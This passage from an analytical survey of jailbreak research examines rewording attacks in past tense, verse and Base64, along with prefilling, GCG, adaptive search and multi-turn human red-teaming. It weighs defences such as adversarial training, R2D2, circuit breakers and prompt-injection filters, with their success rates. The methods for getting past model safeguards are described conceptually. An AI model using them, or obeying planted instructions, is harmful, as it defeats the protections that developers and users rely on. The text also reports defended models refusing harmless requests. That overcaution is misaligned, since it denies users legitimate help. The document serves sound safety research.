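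The attack did worse on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because such requests contain words that mark them as harmful in any tense. It also did poorly on very specific requests, such as one for a poem praising a particular event.

By GPT-4's count, future-tense questions succeeded less often than past-tense ones on every model, but by the other two judges' counts they succeeded more often on R2D2. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal data may contain more requests about future or hypothetical acts, or that models may treat questions about the past as more innocent than questions about plans. They could not inspect the training data, so the reason remains uncertain. Their appendix also prints the past-tense rewriting instruction under the future-tense heading, which makes this part of the study harder to check.

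### Adding the missing tense to the training data

Andriushchenko and Flammarion easily closed the gap by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They tested the model on the other 50. They also added ordinary conversations to the training data so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything, and checked whether it refused 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

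| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack succeeds | Harmless borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The 74% covers all 100 requests. Stopping the attack completely meant refusing more than a fifth of the borderline requests. These requests are chosen to be difficult, so ordinary users would see a lower rate of wrong refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the trade-off.

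Because the test requests were new, the repaired model must have learnt something about past-tense questions in general. But a single other model, following the same instructions, wrote both the training and the test rewrites. Nobody tried another form of wording on the repaired model, not even the future tense, which had worked on a quarter of requests before the repair. That test would have been easy and useful. If training on the past tense also blocked future-tense requests, developers could hope that a modest number of patches would cover most rewordings; otherwise, each patch might protect only against the form of wording it was trained on. The 0% comes from a static evaluation, and an attacker who found the past tense blocked would ask in some other way.

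It is hard to guess which rephrasing will get past a refusal. Refusal training in English carries over fairly well to other languages, which look far more different from English than one tense does from another. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that a model represents a sentence and its translation in much the same way internally but has to keep tenses apart, though they did not test this. If they are right, a tester can't judge how far a prompt is from the training examples by how different it looks.

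### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) had proposed a more general explanation a year earlier in *Jailbroken*. They suggested that safety training fails in two ways, and built attacks from each idea to test it. They tried 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful prompts from the developers' red-teaming, and labelled the answers by hand.

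They call one failure competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, an attacker can tell the model to open its answer with a phrase of eager agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model's training favours following it, and the agreeable opening then makes a refusal unlikely, as it does with GCG. This attack worked on 7 of the 32 prompts for GPT-4, but on only 2 when the researchers replaced the eager phrase with a plain greeting. Another attack, which banned the usual vocabulary of refusals, worked on 8 prompts, but on none when they reversed the rules to encourage apologies. The numbers are small, but these are good tests because they change only the part of the prompt that should matter if this explanation is right. On Claude v1.3, the eager opening never worked,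 and the vocabulary ban worked on 5 prompts.

The other failure is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms that it has never learnt to refuse. Wei and colleagues used Base64, a standard code that turns text into a jumble of letters and digits. Requests written in Base64, with an instruction to answer in Base64, succeeded on 11 of the 32 prompts for GPT-4 and 12 for Claude. They succeeded on one for GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because it lacked GPT-4's ability to read the code.

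When only the request was encoded in Base64, the attack worked on 3 prompts for GPT-4 and none for Claude. When only the answer was encoded, it worked on 2 prompts for GPT-4 and 1 for Claude. Wei and colleagues conclude that encoding the request matters more, but a difference of one prompt is too small to support that. Most of the attack's success clearly came from encoding both, and an unusual output format may itself make refusals less likely.

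Nobody outside the companies knew what was in the safety data for these models, so both explanations are inferred from the models' behaviour, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two explanations "a prominent hypothesis" and said the causes of failure were insufficiently understood.

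Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the success of past-tense requests to mismatched generalisation, and say their fine-tuning experiment confirms this. That seems too strong. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack in Wei and colleagues' 2023 study failed against it, including some that worked well on GPT-4. Wei and colleagues explain those attacks mainly by competing objectives. Extra training examples can therefore fix either kind of failure, so a successful fix doesn't show which kind it was.

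After such a repair, Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless question posed through role play. But for each of the 32 prompts, at least one of the other methods worked. The same was true of GPT-4. The most effective methods combined several simple ones, and the best of them succeeded on 94% of prompts for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that techniques that fail individually against a model can succeed in combination. A developer can't train on all the combinations, because their number grows exponentially with the number of techniques.

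Wei and colleagues doubted that making models larger would solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train for, not from a shortage of data, and each new ability adds another form of request that safety training has to cover. They concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. For instance, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't detect a harmful request written in it.

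### Safety training in the first few tokens

Another account concerns what safety training changes in the model's answers. According to Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, it mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens. Write $h$ for a harmful answer to a request $x$, and $h_1$ for its first token. The model's probability of giving that answer is

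$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make harmful answers very unlikely by reducing only the probability that the model starts one. Such a model would still finish a harmful answer if something got it started.

Qi and colleagues tested this on small open models, using 330 harmful instructions and GPT-4 as judge. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers 69% of the time. When they forced its answers to begin with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. A few opening words were thus enough to make a model without safety training look fairly safe. The researchers then compared the chat version's next-token probabilities with the pretrained model's at each position in a set of harmful answers. The differences were by far the largest at the start.

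Finally, they forced the chat model to begin its reply with the opening of a harmful answer, which is called prefilling. The model's harmfulness rate was 0% without prefilling. The attack succeeded on 42% of instructions with five tokens prefilled and on 57% with forty. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and some commercial interfaces offered it as a feature. GCG's suffixes get a similar result indirectly.

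The usual training methods make this shortcut easy to learn. People who write example answers don't begin with half a set of dangerous instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored only on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces an answer that starts to comply and then refuses.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues propose writing such unnatural examples on purpose. Each contains a harmful request, up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 examples along with ordinary instructions, and the success rate of prefilling fell below 5% at every length they tried. GCG's success rate on AdvBench requests fell from 66% to 19%. Answers to ordinary instructions got only slightly worse. They also found that penalising changes to the first five tokens made it harder for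 someone with fine-tuning access to remove the safety training.

Later work has had the same aim. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes preference training done in stages. Between positions 20 and 100 of an answer, this suppressed harmful tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did, and it made prefilling less effective. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead takes the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and inserts it partway through an answer. The model's internal state at that marker separates harmful from harmless content much more clearly than its state at the last token it wrote.

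How far any of this helps with rephrasing is unclear. Prefilling supplies the start of the answer, so the model skips the refusal it would otherwise give to a plain request. But the model often answers a past-tense question without any prefilling, because it doesn't treat the question as one to refuse. Shallow training might explain why it doesn't stop once its answer turns into instructions, and the recovery examples might teach it to stop. However, Qi and colleagues tested the retrained model only against prefilling, GCG and altered sampling settings, all with the harmful request in plain words.

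### Requests written as verse

The past-tense study covered models from 2024 and earlier. In November 2025, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues published a larger test of rewording, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They put harmful requests into verse and sent them to 25 models from nine developers, trying each prompt once with no follow-up.

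The team used two sets of poems. They wrote 20 by hand, in English and Italian, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Each describes a scene in metaphor and ends with one explicit instruction. According to Infobae's *Un estudio demuestra que la IA falla al analizar textos* (2026), the co-author Federico Pierucci said they had no help from professional writers. For the other set, the DeepSeek-R1 model converted 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard safety benchmark into verse, using five of the hand-written poems as style examples. The table shows the percentage of answers judged unsafe for some of the models tested.

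| Model | 20 hand-written poems | 1,200 prompts, original | 1,200 prompts, in verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 10.2 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95 | 8.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 90 | 2.9 | 55.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70 | 5.1 | 43.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0.8 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| Grok 4 | 35 | 16.0 | 34.4 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
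| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Average of all 25 | 62 | 8.1 | 43.1 |

Verse defeated some models almost every time and hardly affected others, which the averages don't show. The word "universal" in the paper's title therefore overstates the result. The paper sets no threshold for the word, and on the converted prompts verse worked less than 10% of the time on average against OpenAI's models and against Anthropic's. The widely repeated claim that verse is up to 18 times as effective as prose comes from Qwen3-Max, where the success rate with prose was very low. On average, verse raised the rate about fivefold.

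Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. All three were among the 25 models tested, so each helped judge its own answers. Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between these judges and the people who checked 600 of the roughly 60,000 answers. An answer counted as unsafe if it complied at all with a harmful request, whether or not it would help anyone do harm. Bisconti and colleagues call their rates a probable lower bound, but they acknowledge that automated judges tend to label too many answers as harmful, which would push the rates up.

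Twenty poems is a very small sample, and the paper gives no success rate for the same 20 requests in prose. The larger set is compared with the original wording, but not with a prose paraphrase by DeepSeek-R1. Any rewrite might remove some of the words that trigger refusals, so part of the effect may not come from verse. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) is consistent with this. It removed poetic devices one at a time and found that no single device was necessary or sufficient. It also cites follow-up work in which folktales worked slightly better than poems.

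That follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), comes from the same group, Icaro Lab, which is withholding its prompts and the models' answers. The precaution is reasonable, but it keeps outsiders from checking the judges. The lab is a joint project of Sapienza University in Rome and DEXAI, which the news service MLex describes as an AI safety evaluation company, so some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. Taranda (2026) notes in *Ar dzejoli var apiet MI drošības noteikumus. Ko tas mums īsti pasaka?* that the verse study was still a preprint in October 2026. He adds that in later work by the researchers, a model could tell verse from prose with high accuracy. The model evidently recognised the form, so the problem must lie in how it handled the content.

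Even with all these reservations, a rise from 8% to 43% on 1,200 prompts with the same judges is too large to dismiss.

### Models that resisted

The most resistant models were the GPT-5 family and Claude Haiku 4.5, all from the second half of 2025. The study did not investigate why they were more resistant.

Bisconti and colleagues found that smaller models often resisted the attacks better than larger ones from the same developer. The prompts converted to verse succeeded 1.5% of the time against GPT-5 nano, 3.7% against GPT-5 mini and 6.1% against GPT-5. They suggest that a small model may fail to understand the request in a poem. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from Base64 attacks for the same reason, and this protection disappears as models improve. Wei and colleagues included a harmless question in each of their attack formats, which helps to distinguish a refusal from a failure to understand.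 Testing harmless requests in verse would help in the same way here, and would also show whether the resistant models refuse poems regardless of content.

Failure to understand the request is a less likely explanation for GPT-5 itself. OpenAI trained it with the newer reward for safe answers, which in principle should depend less on how the user words the request. That may have helped, but GPT-5 differs from the other models in many ways, and nobody has isolated the effect of this reward.

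A low rate of unsafe answers to prompts automatically converted to verse is also weak evidence of resistance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers to under 10% of the converted prompts but 45% of the hand-written poems. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 9% and 50%. The two sets cover different subjects, which may account for some of the difference. But a person who words a poem carefully may well do better than a single automatic conversion, and the attacker had only one try in both sets, compared with 20 in the past-tense attack.

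All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't carry over directly to 2026 models. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, reports that the researchers tricked 31 systems with verse, but doesn't name them. Developers have replied in general terms. Helen King of Google DeepMind, quoted in La Gaceta's *La poesía puede hackear la IA*, said the company was updating its safeguards to detect harmful intent behind artistic language. An Anthropic spokesperson told the New York Times that Claude has several layers of protection and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". Bisconti and colleagues tested models at their default settings and did not examine additional filters, so their results neither support nor contradict that claim.

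## Models trained to resist known attacks

A developer can respond to each new jailbreak by adding examples of it to the training data, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did with past-tense prompts. Adversarial training automates this. A program searches for prompts that make the model comply, the model is trained to refuse them, and the search resumes against the updated model. The method had already worked for Madry and colleagues' image classifier, so researchers had good reason to try it on language models.

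### A search inside the training loop

Let $q$ be a harmful request, $a(q)$ the prompt that an attacker makes from it, and $\ell(\theta, a(q))$ a loss that is high when a model with weights $\theta$ complies. Adversarial training tries to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\max_{a \in A}\; \ell(\theta, a(q))\right]$$

The inner maximum is the best result the attacker can get from $A$, the set of all changes they could make to the request. The outer minimisation adjusts the model's weights to make that result as poor as possible for the attacker.

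Nobody can compute the inner maximum for text, so developers substitute a search that covers some smaller set $B$. Because $B$ lies inside $A$,

$$\max_{a \in B}\; \ell(\theta, a(q)) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A}\; \ell(\theta, a(q))$$

Training lowers the left side but may not lower the right. For image classifiers, the gap was fairly small because $A$ usually contained only tiny pixel changes, which gradients could explore well. A chatbot user, however, can type anything. A search over suffixes never produces a past-tense question, a poem or a long conversation, so training on its results may not help against them.

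The timing of the search also affects how well the training works. The approach that takes the least compute is to search for attacks once, against the original model, and train on that fixed batch. But those are the worst prompts only for the original weights. As training changes the weights, prompts outside the batch become the worst ones. Once the model refuses everything in the batch, further training on it teaches the model nothing more, even if a new search would succeed at once. Repeating the search during training avoids this but takes more compute.

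### The Purple Problem

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested training against known attacks using a rule with no grey areas. An output was unsafe if it contained the word "purple" and safe otherwise. A real defence can fail because its developer defined harm badly, so that the training examples leave out some harmful outputs, or because the model breaks a well-defined rule. Because the purple rule defines unsafe outputs perfectly, only the second kind of failure, one of enforcement, is possible.

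Kim and colleagues tested whether training could stop models from using the word "purple". They wrote 3,552 questions that invite the word, kept 285 for testing, and used three chat models with 7 billion parameters. Without a defence, the models avoided the word on 11% to 15% of the test questions. After preference training on answers with and without it, they avoided it on all of them. Kim and colleagues then used GCG to search for suffixes that made answers start with the word. With these suffixes attached, the models avoided it on at most 3.5% of the questions.

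Kim and colleagues then tried adversarial training. They computed ten suffixes against the preference-trained models, attached them at random to half of the training questions, and trained the models again. They tested the retrained models with ten new suffixes, also computed against the models from before this step, and the models avoided the word every time. When they ran GCG against the retrained models, the avoidance rates fell to 8.7%, 0% and 7.7%. A designer who ran only the first test could easily have reported a defence that generalises to unseen attacks.

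The training did make attacks take more computation. For one of the models, GCG needed a suffix of 20 tokens and 100 steps before any defence, 100 tokens and 500 steps after preference training, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after adversarial training. Another model, Llama 2 chat, resisted GCG surprisingly well until the researchers removed the template that normally surrounds a user's message. Someone running the model on their own computer can do this, but the user of a hosted chatbot can't.

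Kim and colleagues argue that if models can't enforce such a simple rule, there is serious doubt that they can enforce complicated ones. The argument has some force, but the simple rule also helps the attacker, because one word is enough to break it and GCG can optimise for that word directly instead of for a stand-in. The experiment shows most clearly that a defence can score 100% on new suffixes of a familiar kind and still give almost no protection against a fresh search.

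Defences that process the prompt did little better. Paraphrasing the prompt and filtering it by perplexity both stopped nearly all the ordinary GCG suffixes, but Kim and colleagues got past the paraphraser by adding an instruction that made it copy the suffix unchanged, and past the filter by putting ordinary prose in front. They go too far in saying that no classifier based on perplexity or length could have stopped the second method, because Jain and colleagues had designed their windowed filter for this case.

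Checking the output for the word works perfectly only because the word defines exactly which outputs are forbidden. An output filter for harm can enforce a definition, but the developer still has to supply a good one. When the researchers used the HarmBench benchmark's own harm classifier as an output filter, it rejected 64.3% of the Llama 2 chat model's answers on SQuAD, a harmless reading-comprehension test.

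### R2D2

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a model against attacks that they recomputed during training, a method they call Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). They did this to show how their benchmark could help researchers develop attacks and defences together. Most of the paper concerns the benchmark itself, a set of 510 harmful behaviours on which they compared 18 attacks and 33 models.

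GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model of this size, far too slow to start afresh at every training step. Mazeika and colleagues instead kept a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training. At each step they drew 8 prompts, improved each with 5 steps of GCG against the current model, and then updated the model. After every 50 updates they reset 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The 500 updates took 16 hours on eight data-centre processors.

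For each attack prompt $x$ with target opening $t$, the update combines two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\left(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)$$

The first loss penalises the model for giving probability to the opening that GCG optimises for. The second rewards a fixed refusal in its place. A third, on ordinary instructions, is meant to keep the model useful.

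R2D2 worked well against GCG, the attack used in its training. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of test behaviours, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version, as judged by a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. Every other attack also succeeded less often against R2D2 than against Zephyr 7B, a model built from the same base with similar code. But the gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG. PAIR, which rewords the whole request, still succeeded on 48% of behaviours, and a related method called TAP on 61%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train against several different attacks.

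It is hard to tell how much adversarial training reduced R2D2's usefulness. On MT-Bench, which scores a model's conversational answers out of ten, Mazeika and colleagues report 6.0 for R2D2 and 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct, a drop of about 8%, and describe general performance as preserved. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports 6.0 and 7.6 for the same two models, a drop of 21%, though the figure in its text is "over 8%". Neither comparison isolates the effect of the adversarial training, because R2D2 started from Mistral's pretrained base model and not from the Instruct version. Zephyr would have been a better comparison than Mistral 7B Instruct.

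### Changing the shape of the prompt

R2D2 had learnt to refuse prompts made up of a request followed by a strange suffix. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, noticed this and used prompts with a different structure. They tested 50 requests from AdvBench and counted an attack as a success only if GPT-4 rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harmfulness.

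The researchers' usual attack adds a suffix to a hand-written prompt template. A random search then changes a few neighbouring tokens of the suffix at a time, keeping each change that makes the model more likely to begin its reply with a chosen word of agreement. The search needs the model's output probabilities but not its gradients. Against R2D2, the template alone succeeded on 8% of the 50 requests, and adding the search raised this only to 12%. The researchers then switched to a prompt containing an example of the unwanted behaviour for the model to imitate. This prompt alone succeeded on 90% of the requests, and adding the search raised this to 100%.

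A developer relying on HarmBench's suite of attacks would have overestimated R2D2's robustness, because R2D2 had the third-lowest average attack success rate of all the models Mazeika and colleagues tested. Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that even a large suite of fixed attacks can greatly overestimate robustness in this way. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still recommends HarmBench for developing attacks and defences together, and it is useful for that.

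The prompt that broke R2D2 was less effective on Llama 2. No single method worked well on every model, and the researchers found the right one for each by trying several. The table gives some of their results.

| Target model | Method that did poorly | Success rate | Method that reached 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Usual template with suffix search | 12% | Prompt with an example to imitate, plus search |
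| Llama-2-Chat-7B | Usual template alone | 0% | Search starting from a suffix that worked on an easier request |
| GPT-4o | Usual template alone | 0% | Template rewritten for this model, plus search |
| Claude 3 Opus | Template and suffix transferred from GPT-4 | 0% | Template with the start of the answer prefilled |

Anyone who had tried only the methods in the second column would have called these models robust. The models were vulnerable to different attacks because they came from different training runs and companies, and some had weaknesses in their interfaces. For example, Anthropic let customers prefill an answer but didn't reveal output probabilities, while OpenAI revealed the probabilities but didn't allow prefilling.

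The 100% figures come from attacks that were allowed repeated tries. Random search could restart up to ten times, and attacks on Claude 2.1 took up to 100 restarts. GPT-4 also wrongly counted some of Claude 2.1's answers as harmful. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that even an answer with a perfect score may not really help an attacker. They describe current models as "completely non-robust to adversarial attacks", which is fair for attackers with this much access. But a company can withdraw prefilling or output probabilities, and an attacker then has to find another method.

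### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues tried to build a defence that did not require searching for attacks. Several of them had published the original suffix attack in 2023, and the group presents the new method as a response to it on the website of the AI security company Gray Swan AI. Andriushchenko, a co-author, had broken R2D2 earlier in 2024.

As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers represents every token as a vector. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write a harmful answer, whichever prompt led it there. If training disrupts those states, nobody needs to list the prompts. Their method, representation rerouting, uses examples $x_s$ of harmful text and examples $x_r$ of text that the model should handle as before. Writing $h_0$ for the original model's vectors and $h_\theta$ for those of the model in training, it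 minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\left(0,\; \cos\left(h_0(x_s),\, h_\theta(x_s)\right)\right) + c_r \left\lVert h_0(x_r) - h_\theta(x_r) \right\rVert_2$$

The first term reaches zero when the new vectors for harmful text are at right angles to the old ones, so later layers no longer receive the information required to continue that text. The second term keeps all other vectors close to their original values. During training, the weight $c_s$ falls and $c_r$ rises. The trained model typically starts a harmful answer and then produces gibberish.

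A safety-trained model refuses harmful requests, so it rarely enters the states that the method is meant to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the request from many examples and fed the model only the harmful answer. They also included refusals among the examples of behaviour to preserve, so that the model would still decline harmful requests.

The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests on which attacks succeeded, according to HarmBench's classifier with manual checks. Cygnet is a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with related methods.

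| Attack | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| TAP, transferred | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
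| Optimised input vectors | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

R2D2 did slightly better against GCG, the attack it was trained on, but circuit breakers did far better against most other attacks without having trained on any of them. MT-Bench scores barely changed. Llama-3's rate of wrongful refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on a test built from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

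Circuit breakers still depend on their training examples, which are harmful outputs rather than attacks. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strongest in that category and similar ones. Someone still has to decide what counts as harm and collect examples of it, work that the Purple Problem removes.

The table's low success rate for attacks that optimise the input vectors directly should have made readers cautious. These attacks can use vectors that don't correspond to real words, which gives them much more freedom than someone typing a prompt. In work on image classifiers, attacks with no limit on their changes normally succeed every time, so a low success rate suggests that the attack is faulty. Zou and colleagues had also chosen their training settings using a fixed set of HarmBench attacks, and they did not design any attack specifically to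 defeat circuit breakers.

Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, soon tried to break this defence. They observed that the attacks in the original evaluation try to make the model begin its reply with a particular kind of agreeable opening. When they instead targeted an opening that went straight into the content, the model was moderately vulnerable. A second attack, guided by the model's internal activations, broke it easily, even when they required the prompt to be fluent text. Both attacks need the model's weights, which were public.

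### Half an hour in a chat window

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave human red-teamers limited access to the model. The red-teamers could chat with it for as many turns as they liked and choose between three settings for how randomly it picked its words. They couldn't see its weights or probabilities, or prefill its responses.

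Li and colleagues tested four defences, all built on Llama-3-8B, on 240 HarmBench behaviours. Two were the circuit-breaker model and Cygnet. The third used latent adversarial training, which aims to cover many possible prompts at once by having the inner search alter the model's internal activations instead of its input text. The fourth, DeRTa, trains the model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer, like the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues. The study deliberately left out R2D2 and other defences trained against one specific attack.

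Up to three people tried to elicit each behaviour, working separately for at most 30 minutes each. An attempt counted as a success only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o accepted it. GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had accepted. The table gives the percentage of behaviours on which the attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | People |
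|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DeRTa | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| Cygnet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 |

Cygnet appeared to resist automated attacks better than plain circuit breakers did, but it resisted human attackers less well. Li and colleagues took Cygnet's automated results from its developers' paper, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest. Even so, a developer who used the automated scores to choose between the two would probably have chosen wrongly. Successful human attacks took between 13 and 17 minutes on average.

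The title attributes the result to human attackers and multiple turns, but the study didn't test their effects separately. About 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn, but there was no comparison with red-teamers limited to a single turn. The red-teamers also adapted to each defence, whereas the automated attacks ran with their default settings. Some of the gap may therefore come from comparing adaptive attacks with static ones. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a direct comparison between humans and programs, and note that the human work cost orders of magnitude more.

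More seriously, they report no human success rate for Llama-3-8B without any added defence, so it is unclear whether circuit breakers stopped many attacks that would otherwise have worked or very few. The only hint comes from red-teamers' informal comments. One who worked on latent adversarial training found the model "marginally more difficult to break" than normal Llama 3, while others called it one of the hardest they had faced.

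One red-teamer reported that a trick they had used constantly on Cygnet was almost useless against latent adversarial training, but they soon found another that worked. Several suspected that certain words set off the gibberish produced by models with circuit breakers, and avoided those words. In the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a commenter disputes that this is the main mechanism, pointing out that the model also rejects harmful requests in French and a euphemistic one with no obvious trigger word. Both views could be right if the training examples made some words strong signals of harm, but not the only ones.

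Some red-teamers also found the defended models annoying to use, and one said they were all too safe. Conversations with the circuit-breaker model could become useless after a single burst of gibberish. These complaints seem inconsistent with the small rise in wrongful refusals that Zou and colleagues measured, but people who spend all day asking about subjects close to forbidden ones will run into such problems much more often than ordinary users.

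Li and colleagues ran a smaller test on unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They applied RMU, the method from which circuit breakers developed, and asked red-teamers to recover answers to 43 biosecurity questions. The red-teamers had no technical background in the subject, but after 240 hours of work in total, their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. The model could evidently still produce some of the knowledge that the training was supposed to erase.

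Zou and colleagues limited their claim to single-turn conversations, so the multi-turn results fall outside it. That limit doesn't answer Thompson and Sklar, whose attacks didn't depend on a long conversation, or Nasr and colleagues, who included circuit breakers among the twelve defences they attacked in 2025. Circuit breakers did resist attacks better than R2D2 when neither had trained on them, and they resisted human attackers better than the other three defences. But an attacker with up to three half-hour tries still succeeded about half the time.

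## Twelve published defences tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, including circuit breakers. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, and 100% of the time against circuit breakers on HarmBench. Nasr and colleagues tested circuit breakers and RPO against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection. A model can refuse a jailbreak, but in a prompt injection the user has done nothing wrong, so the model has to ignore the planted instruction and still finish the user's task.

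Zhan and colleagues had run a similar test earlier in 2025. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that they bypassed all eight prompt injection defences they examined, with success rates above 50%. Nasr and colleagues extended the result to jailbreak defences.

### One loop, four kinds of attacker

Every attack in the study repeats the same four steps. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores them by running them against the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates the method that produces the next batch. The attacks differ mainly in how they come up with candidates.

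A gradient attack such as GCG proposes token swaps. Nasr and colleagues used one only against RPO.

In their reinforcement learning attack, a language model with no safety training writes candidate attacks. It sends one to the defended system, receives the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. After 32 sessions on each test case, training adjusts the attacking model's weights to favour whatever scored well. In PAIR, the rewriting model's weights stay fixed, so it learns only from the text in its context. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacking model the methods section of the paper describing each defence. The score usually included the probability that the target assigned to the output the attacker wanted, which many commercial services don't reveal.

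The third attack is an evolutionary search. It keeps a pool of earlier attempts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to write eight new ones from a few of them and their results. A second model grades each result from 1 to 10, because a record of only success or failure wouldn't guide the search until its first success. The search groups candidates by length and by how much they differ from one another, and keeps the best in each group so that variants of one idea don't fill the pool. It could make up to 800 queries per test case, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Nasr and colleagues tried two versions of the algorithm and doubt that the choice matters much.

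The last method was to pay people to do it, through a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

### Results on AgentDojo

Nasr and colleagues ran most of the prompt injection tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model acts as an assistant with tools such as email and a calendar. The user sets a task, and one of the tools returns text containing a planted instruction, for example to email a stranger. AgentDojo itself checks whether the model followed the planted instruction.

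The table gives percentages. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo. Both attacks ran on 80 test cases. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks the system completed across the whole benchmark with no attack. MetaSecAlign is itself a fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B model, so its row doesn't involve Gemini or GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
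|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |
| MetaSecAlign (own model) | 5 | 96 | – | 73 |

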